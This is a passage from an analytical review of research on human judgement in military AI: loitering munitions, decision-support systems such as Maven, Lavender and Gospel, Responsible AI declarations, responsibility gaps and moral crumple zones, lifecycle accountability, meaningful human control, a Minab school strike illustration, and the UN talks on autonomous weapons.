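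Most of this is evidence about what the weapons could do. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) lists manufacturers' brochures and press releases from defence ministries among its sources. A company may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to critics, and STM may have done both in its statements about the Kargu-2. The study also contains little about AI in the modern sense. Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies for only two of the 24 models, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

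Bode and Watts urge states to retain and strengthen "the current standard of real-time, direct human assessment" of targeting decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about norms. If that is the current standard, states have not simply accepted a reduced human role. Bode and Watts could plausibly answer that the standard still requires a person's approval, but that the approval has come to involve less judgement. However, a catalogue of weapons can't show how much judgement operators exercised in the past or exercise now.

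### Decision support in current wars

Nadibaidze and colleagues extended the work to software that does not itself fire weapons. Their 2024 review covers Project Maven, systems reportedly used in the Russia-Ukraine war, and three Israeli systems reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Bode and Huelss cite public reports that commanders in Ukraine used a platform from the American company Palantir that outlined likely scenarios and suggested battlefield moves.

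The review found a risk that, in some situations, people are not involved enough or don't think critically enough about targets. In 2025 Bode went further, writing that patterns of use risk turning military personnel into "cogs" in a larger system. She also noted that armed forces plan for the changes they want from the software, such as better intelligence, and pay less attention to unintended ones.

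Nadibaidze and her colleagues relied on scholarship, policy reports, press articles and what they heard at meetings. They say it is often hard to establish which technologies a system contains and, without privileged access, to identify its precise role in a particular attack. They present the cases as indicative of trends. Bode later argued that the reported cases show diverse uses and can therefore be treated as representative. Her conclusion goes too far, because journalists tend to pursue controversial systems and armed forces may keep the ordinary ones secret.

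Findings from air defence may also apply only in part here. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military systems, warns that criticisms of one type of system will not always transfer to others. Phalanx shoots at missiles that will arrive in seconds, while staff reviewing a list of buildings may have all day unless a commander sets a shorter deadline. Because the army controls the timing in much deliberate targeting, a hurried review is easier to avoid and harder to excuse than in air defence. In all three kinds of system the person increasingly supervises a machine's work, but that similarity doesn't prove that states apply one norm to all of them.

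### Responsible AI and the three countries

HuMach's own case studies start from what governments promise. The project page says the researchers draw on the Responsible AI agenda in "some Western states" without naming them, but a 2024 job advertisement from the Center for War Studies lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The successful applicant would spend two years from January 2025 studying these states' policies and practices to assess how far human-machine interaction is a core concern of the agenda. The advertisement calls the three-country study an "ambition", so the choice of countries may have changed.

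Responsible AI joined the international agenda in 2023. In February, the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and more than 55 states supported its Call to Action. The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy the same year, and 50 other states had endorsed it by January 2024. A second REAIM summit followed in Seoul in September 2024. The Call to Action refers to ensuring human oversight of AI systems, and the Declaration calls for senior officials to oversee their development and deployment, but neither document is a treaty.

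In the essay that laid the basis for HuMach, Bode and Nadibaidze called Responsible AI a "floating signifier", a term that people define differently depending on their interests. They wrote that most participants at The Hague agreed that it was important to be responsible, but disagreed on how to do it. The initiatives shared commitments to international law, accountability, oversight and training, but did not specify what appropriate human-machine interaction would be. An army that gives its reviewers 90 seconds per target and one that gives them a day could both claim to practise human oversight.

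Bode and Nadibaidze credited the agenda with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons to decision support and the whole system lifecycle. They also noted that the agenda's vagueness benefits governments that favour voluntary guidelines over a binding treaty. These governments can sign a broad declaration and argue that it is enough.

Vague wording is common in diplomacy, and states sometimes need it to agree on anything. Bode's account of norms makes the finding more serious, because it suggests that if a declaration doesn't say what "appropriate" oversight means, the routines of armed forces will probably determine it. HuMach could check whether this is happening by comparing what the three governments promise with what their forces do.

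The published record on the three countries is uneven:

- **United States.** Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said that the Replicator initiative, a plan to produce large numbers of expendable autonomous systems, would keep to the department's responsible and ethical approach. The term thus accompanied a rapid expansion of autonomy. Both this statement and the Political Declaration come from the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025, and they are weak evidence of American policy in 2026.
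- **United Kingdom.** The Ministry of Defence has placed the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics "at the core of future military advantage". That is a goal for military performance, and it leaves open how much the human contributes. The 2014 promise that a person assesses every target is more specific, but it predates most of the software in question.
- **Switzerland.** As a neutral country outside NATO, it could show which ideas about responsibility are particular to the two allies. But it is not fighting a war, so researchers would probably have to study its procurement, training and exercises instead of live targeting.

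### Limits of the method

Practice theory directs researchers to what people do, rather than to what governments are willing to say in policy documents. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that operational routines leave few written traces, and recommend interviews and participant observation, in which a researcher spends time with the people being studied. Few armies are likely to let an outsider watch them choose targets. Retired operators might talk more freely, and a training exercise would reveal more than a strategy paper, though people who know they are being watched may check targets more carefully than usual.

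AutoPractices got around the secrecy by asking stakeholders directly. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025) groups their contributions under themes such as the principle that AI systems should not replace human decision-making. The contributions are useful evidence of norms, meaning what informed people think should happen, but not of what happens in a military headquarters.

Bode is also close to the agenda that HuMach studies. Her 2025 paper on norms appeared in a series for the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government set up. The British foreign ministry funded the series, but the experts were free to choose their topics. Nothing suggests that the funding affected her conclusions, which are critical of current practice. Such contacts may help the researchers gain access, but they could also make it harder to treat the agenda as an object of study.

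The three Western states in HuMach's reported selection can't represent all armed forces. The selection leaves out China, Japan and Russia, which AutoNorms studied along with the United States. It also leaves out Israel, Ukraine and Turkey, whose forces or companies figure prominently in the earlier studies. If norms come from practice, the states that use these systems most may shape those norms more than the states with the most careful policies.

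The selection makes more sense for the narrower question of whether governments that promise responsible use have thought about how AI affects the people who work with it. If they haven't, governments that promise less probably haven't either, but if they have, we can conclude little about the others.

Asking operators and commanders what they think of their own routines would test Bode's theory more directly. Suppose a unit usually spends 90 seconds on each target. If its members think that is enough, and new recruits learn to think so too, the routine has become a norm in Bode's sense. If they call it a bad compromise and ask for more reviewers, the routine is normal but not yet considered appropriate.

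## Who is responsible when agency is distributed

Suppose one of the three reviewers in the fuel-supply example approves a building as a target after 90 seconds, and the strike kills the staff of a working dairy. An investigator will probably start with her, because she made the decision. But an engineer, the intelligence staff and a senior officer had already made choices that limited hers. Legal and moral responsibility falls on people, not software, and it is unclear which of these people should answer for the deaths.

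The philosopher Andreas Matthias named one version of this difficulty the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either. The gap probably covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the software mistook the dairy for a depot because engineers had trained it mostly on desert terrain, someone could have foreseen the mistake.

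In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that in a complex system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Bode applies this to people in the loop, who may have limited agency in a decision but still be seen as bearing the main moral responsibility for it.

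A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, whereas a moral crumple zone leads people to blame the wrong person. Either can result from nominal control, in which a person only appears to be in charge. For example, if a reviewer lacked the time to judge, an investigator who doesn't notice this will blame the reviewer, while one who notices but looks no further will blame nobody.

### Two conclusions from the same idea

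In her January 2025 policy brief, Bode concludes that distributed agency deepens the responsibility gap. She writes that international law must be addressed to human beings, but AI now affects both how militaries reach decisions and what they decide. She also fears that people will lose moral agency, the capacity to judge right and wrong and remain responsible for their choices, as working with AI makes killing more systematic and routine.

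Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, conclude more hopefully that responsibility should extend to people who made decisions much earlier. Ariel Conn worked with Bode on AutoPractices. Their article builds on a framework from a research group they both belonged to at the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body, and its conclusion is not a HuMach finding.

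Conn and Bode start with conventional weapons. If one of these goes wrong, they assume that the cause is a mistake by the user, a mistake by someone earlier, such as a developer or procurement officer, or physical damage. Because the weapon is predictable, investigators can usually work out which it was. Systems that use AI are harder to predict. People have least control over them at the time of use and more during research, design, testing and procurement, so Conn and Bode would also look for responsible people at those earlier stages. They would ask what happens if a person permits the deployment of a system that then misidentifies a target, instead of asking what happens if a system misidentifies a target.

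The two conclusions are compatible up to a point. Anyone who looks only at the moment of use will find a gap in responsibility, and looking at earlier decisions may fill it. But in the brief, Bode refers to the "substantive agency" of AI technologies, whereas Conn and Bode warn against language suggesting that a system "simply has agency", because such language hides the human decisions behind the outcome. If the machine contributes something that no person chose, finding more people who were involved will not account for the whole outcome. Otherwise, the gap appears mostly because no one has looked for the people who made the earlier decisions.

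### What Conn and Bode propose

The IEEE framework divides the system lifecycle into nine stages and adds five activities that continue throughout, including risk assessment and the transfer of responsibility and knowledge from one group to the next. Conn and Bode want someone to be responsible at every stage, and documents showing who that was. They also want repeated testing and training, and want testers to warn others if a system seems to turn its users into button pushers.

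One tool they recommend is the Human Readiness Level, a rating from 1 to 9 of how far developers have evaluated a technology for human use. It corresponds to the Technology Readiness Levels that NASA developed, which measure whether the technology itself works. A program might recognise fuel depots very accurately and still get a low human rating because nobody had checked whether reviewers could keep up with its list. The US Department of Defense adopted a standard for these ratings in 2025. A low rating would warn the officials who approve a system, and if they approved it anyway, an investigator could ask them why. The rating doesn't determine who is to blame, though, and the evidence that it improves design is still early.

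Another borrowed idea, "policy knots", comes from research on social computing. Policy, design and practice affect one another as a technology develops, so the people in charge of each should stay in contact. For instance, if reviewers report that nominations arrive too fast to check, designers could change the screen and commanders could change the number of targets per shift.

Conn and Bode also specify when responsibility should shift away from users. If users weren't trained on the interface, couldn't keep up with the data or didn't understand the system's limits, it may be unreasonable to hold them, or even their commanders, accountable, and earlier decision-makers may have to answer instead. The reviewer with 90 seconds would have a good defence under this standard.

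*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025), an article from AutoNorms research published in the same journal on the same day, covers the lifecycle more broadly. It sets out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns, at stages from before development to the review after use. It presents these concerns as questions for the people at each stage to resolve, so the article is more useful for preventing harm than for deciding who is responsible for it.

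### Many hands, criminal law and the state

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Looking earlier in the lifecycle brings in more people. The engineer, the intelligence staff, the screen's designer and the senior officer could each have made a defensible choice, and the dairy workers would still have been killed. Good records would show who made each choice, but not how much blame each person deserves.

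Commanders could also use the long list of contributors to excuse themselves. Conn and Bode try to prevent this by insisting that political and military leaders remain responsible for the use of force. It would help to distinguish between the earlier decisions by what each person knew and could change. The senior officer knew there were 120 targets to review in one hour, and could have assigned more reviewers. The engineer may never have heard of the operation. Both made their decisions before the approval, but the case against the officer is much stronger.

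Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires that a person acted with intent and knowledge. An engineer who chose poor training images did not intend to kill dairy workers. A prosecutor would also have to show that the choice caused the deaths, even though several people made their own decisions in between. Commanders can be liable for crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing. But if the reviewer made an honest mistake, she probably committed no war crime, so her commander would not be liable under this rule.

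Conn and Bode define responsibility legally, to cover both war crimes and wrongful acts by states, but they don't work out how an early decision would satisfy the elements of a crime. They say that states may need new or updated laws to hold the people who make such decisions accountable. Their case is stronger for accountability, by which they mean that officials or institutions must answer for their actions and that there is some recourse when they fail in their obligations. An army can dismiss an official, cancel a contract or withdraw a program without proving that anyone intended harm.

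Holding the state responsible avoids much of the problem. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whichever member was at fault, so a court need not divide the blame among the intelligence staff, the senior officer and the reviewer. The engineer may work for a private company, but the officials who bought and tested her software usually work for the state. A claimant would still have to show that the state broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target, and find a court with jurisdiction. The army would not learn from a successful claim whose work needed to change.

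### Control without a person in the loop

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, thinks some people in the debate look for responsibility in the wrong place. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control after its user can no longer guide or recall it, because the user exercises that control beforehand by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the types of target.

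Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander who knows this would keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles. If the weapon destroys a tank, it has done what the commander wanted. Even if it hits a bulldozer despite these precautions, Wood thinks the commander was still in control, because the commander knowingly took that risk. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

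Wood is partly responding to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its actions be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding. Wood objects that a thermostat responds to no moral reasons, yet its owner controls it. If a sick visitor needs a warmer room and the owner forgets to turn up the heat, the owner is at fault and the thermostat is still under control.

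Wood calls systems that carry out a person's decision "will-extending" and systems to which people hand over the decision itself "will-offloading". His main example of will-offloading is decision-support software, though he doesn't think all such software has this effect. People tend to defer to the machine because it gives its recommendation first, and may do so even when they formally approve every strike. Wood therefore shares Bode's worry about the people who review these recommendations, and he contributed as an expert to the AutoPractices Project's toolkit. They disagree mainly about off-the-loop systems, which Wood thinks may leave responsibility clearer than systems with a person in the loop.

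The anti-tank weapon is a favourable case, because tanks are distinctive and the commander knows what the sensors confuse them with. Such limits are much harder to set for software that looks for suspected fighters by their patterns of behaviour. Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. Whether a commander can be competent depends on what testers found and passed on, so even under Wood's view an investigator has to examine some of the earlier stages.

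His argument may be even harder to defend for AI agents. Jovana Davidovic argued in April 2026 that agents built on language models make human judgement harder to retain. If a commander gives an agent a broad goal and the agent works out the steps itself, the commander has deliberately set fewer limits. The AutoPractices Project also expects agentic AI to require changes to some of its recommended practices.

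### An illustration: the Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, illustrates how these views could guide an investigation. This illustration is not a finding by Bode, Conn or Wood, and the public facts are too incomplete to assign blame.

Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

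| Approach | Decisions to examine |
|---|---|
| Final approval only | Who approved the strike, and what that person saw |
| Conn and Bode | Who decided how often to update the target data, who tested how the system shows the age of its data, and who trained the users |
| Wood | Whether commanders knew the system's limits and restricted its use accordingly, or deferred to what it recommended |
| State responsibility | Whether American forces as a whole took the precautions that the law requires |

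If outdated intelligence was the cause, the error may have existed before any software processed the intelligence, and staff working from paper maps could have made it too. If someone gave a warning, at least one person was able to question the target, and an investigator would want to know who received the warning and what they could have done about it. The pace of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, is suggestive but proves little, because many teams may have worked in parallel on targets that staff had validated weeks earlier.

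Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. This isn't evidence that Claude contributed, but it shows why Conn and Bode want knowledge to pass between stages in both directions, since a developer can't correct a fault that appears in use if it never hears about it.

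### Steps, practices and records

Bode's 2025 brief recommends four steps for militaries and governments. They should first recognise that working with AI changes how people decide, then map their own practices along the spectrum from human to machine agency. Third, they should judge where a shift towards the machine is acceptable. Bode suggests that such a shift may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. Finally, they should turn these judgements into principles and practical guidelines. The mapping is the difficult step, because an army may judge its own practices too favourably.

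The AutoPractices Project's toolkit, published in January 2026, is much more specific. The team collected survey answers from October 2024 to March 2025, interviewed experts and held two workshops, one online and one in Odense. It then drafted the toolkit and revised it after asking the 21 workshop participants for comments. Of the toolkit's 54 sets of practices, 36 belong to the first five stages of the lifecycle, from pre-development to training, and only six belong to the stages at which commanders and operators use a system.

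Testers should check whether users understand what the interface shows and can act on it, as well as whether the software works. In the fuel-supply example, they could give reviewers a list with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch in 90 seconds. If reviewers catch few, officials would know before any operation that an hour is too short for 120 targets.

Another practice is to set risk thresholds before development, with stronger human intervention at each higher threshold. When the system is in use, interventions could include slowing it down, overriding it or having several operators review a targeting decision. The AutoPractices Project also recommends an equivalent of an aircraft's black box, which would record malfunctions and what the people involved saw and understood. The project notes that this would require AI whose reasoning people can interpret, which not all current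 systems provide.

The project's account of its method includes no trial with a military unit. The stage it calls implementation consisted of writing the toolkit. The practices therefore rest on the judgement of the contributing experts, many of whom know the field well, but nobody has shown that the practices help people catch more errors. The AutoPractices Project acknowledges that many of the practices are already routine for other military systems and that documentation alone does not reduce risk. Like Wood, it assumes that the people involved act in good faith, so the toolkit offers little protection against a commander who wants a quick approval and doesn't care how he gets it.

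In June 2026, Bode (2026) chose two ideas from this work for the UN meeting in Geneva. The first was contestation, meaning that users should be able to check an AI system's output against other sources, challenge it and report problems to the people who built and tested the system. The second was consistent documentation of knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command.

Contestation would give the reviewer some real control if she has time to use it. Badly designed documentation could make her position worse. A log that records only her name and the time she clicked "approve" would make it easier to treat her as the crumple zone. To support Conn and Bode's approach, the log would also have to record how long she had, what the screen showed, who set the deadline and whether anyone had objected.

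### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been working on a "rolling text", a draft that changes as the talks proceed. As Wood notes, the 2025 version no longer uses the phrase "meaningful human control" and refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It requires that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use, and that they operate it under a responsible chain of command.

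According to Bode, paragraph 20 of the 2026 version lists specific measures to implement human judgement and control and to promote responsibility and accountability. She thinks they appear designed to keep human control from existing in name only, though the text does not contain such a statement. The draft is not a treaty. In January 2026 the AutoPractices Project reported that states still disagreed about whether to negotiate binding rules, and it did not expect more detailed provisions soon.

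The text also covers only autonomous weapons. The software that nominated the dairy as a target would fall outside it, because a person approved the strike. States have discussed decision support in other forums, including the informal exchanges at which Bode spoke.
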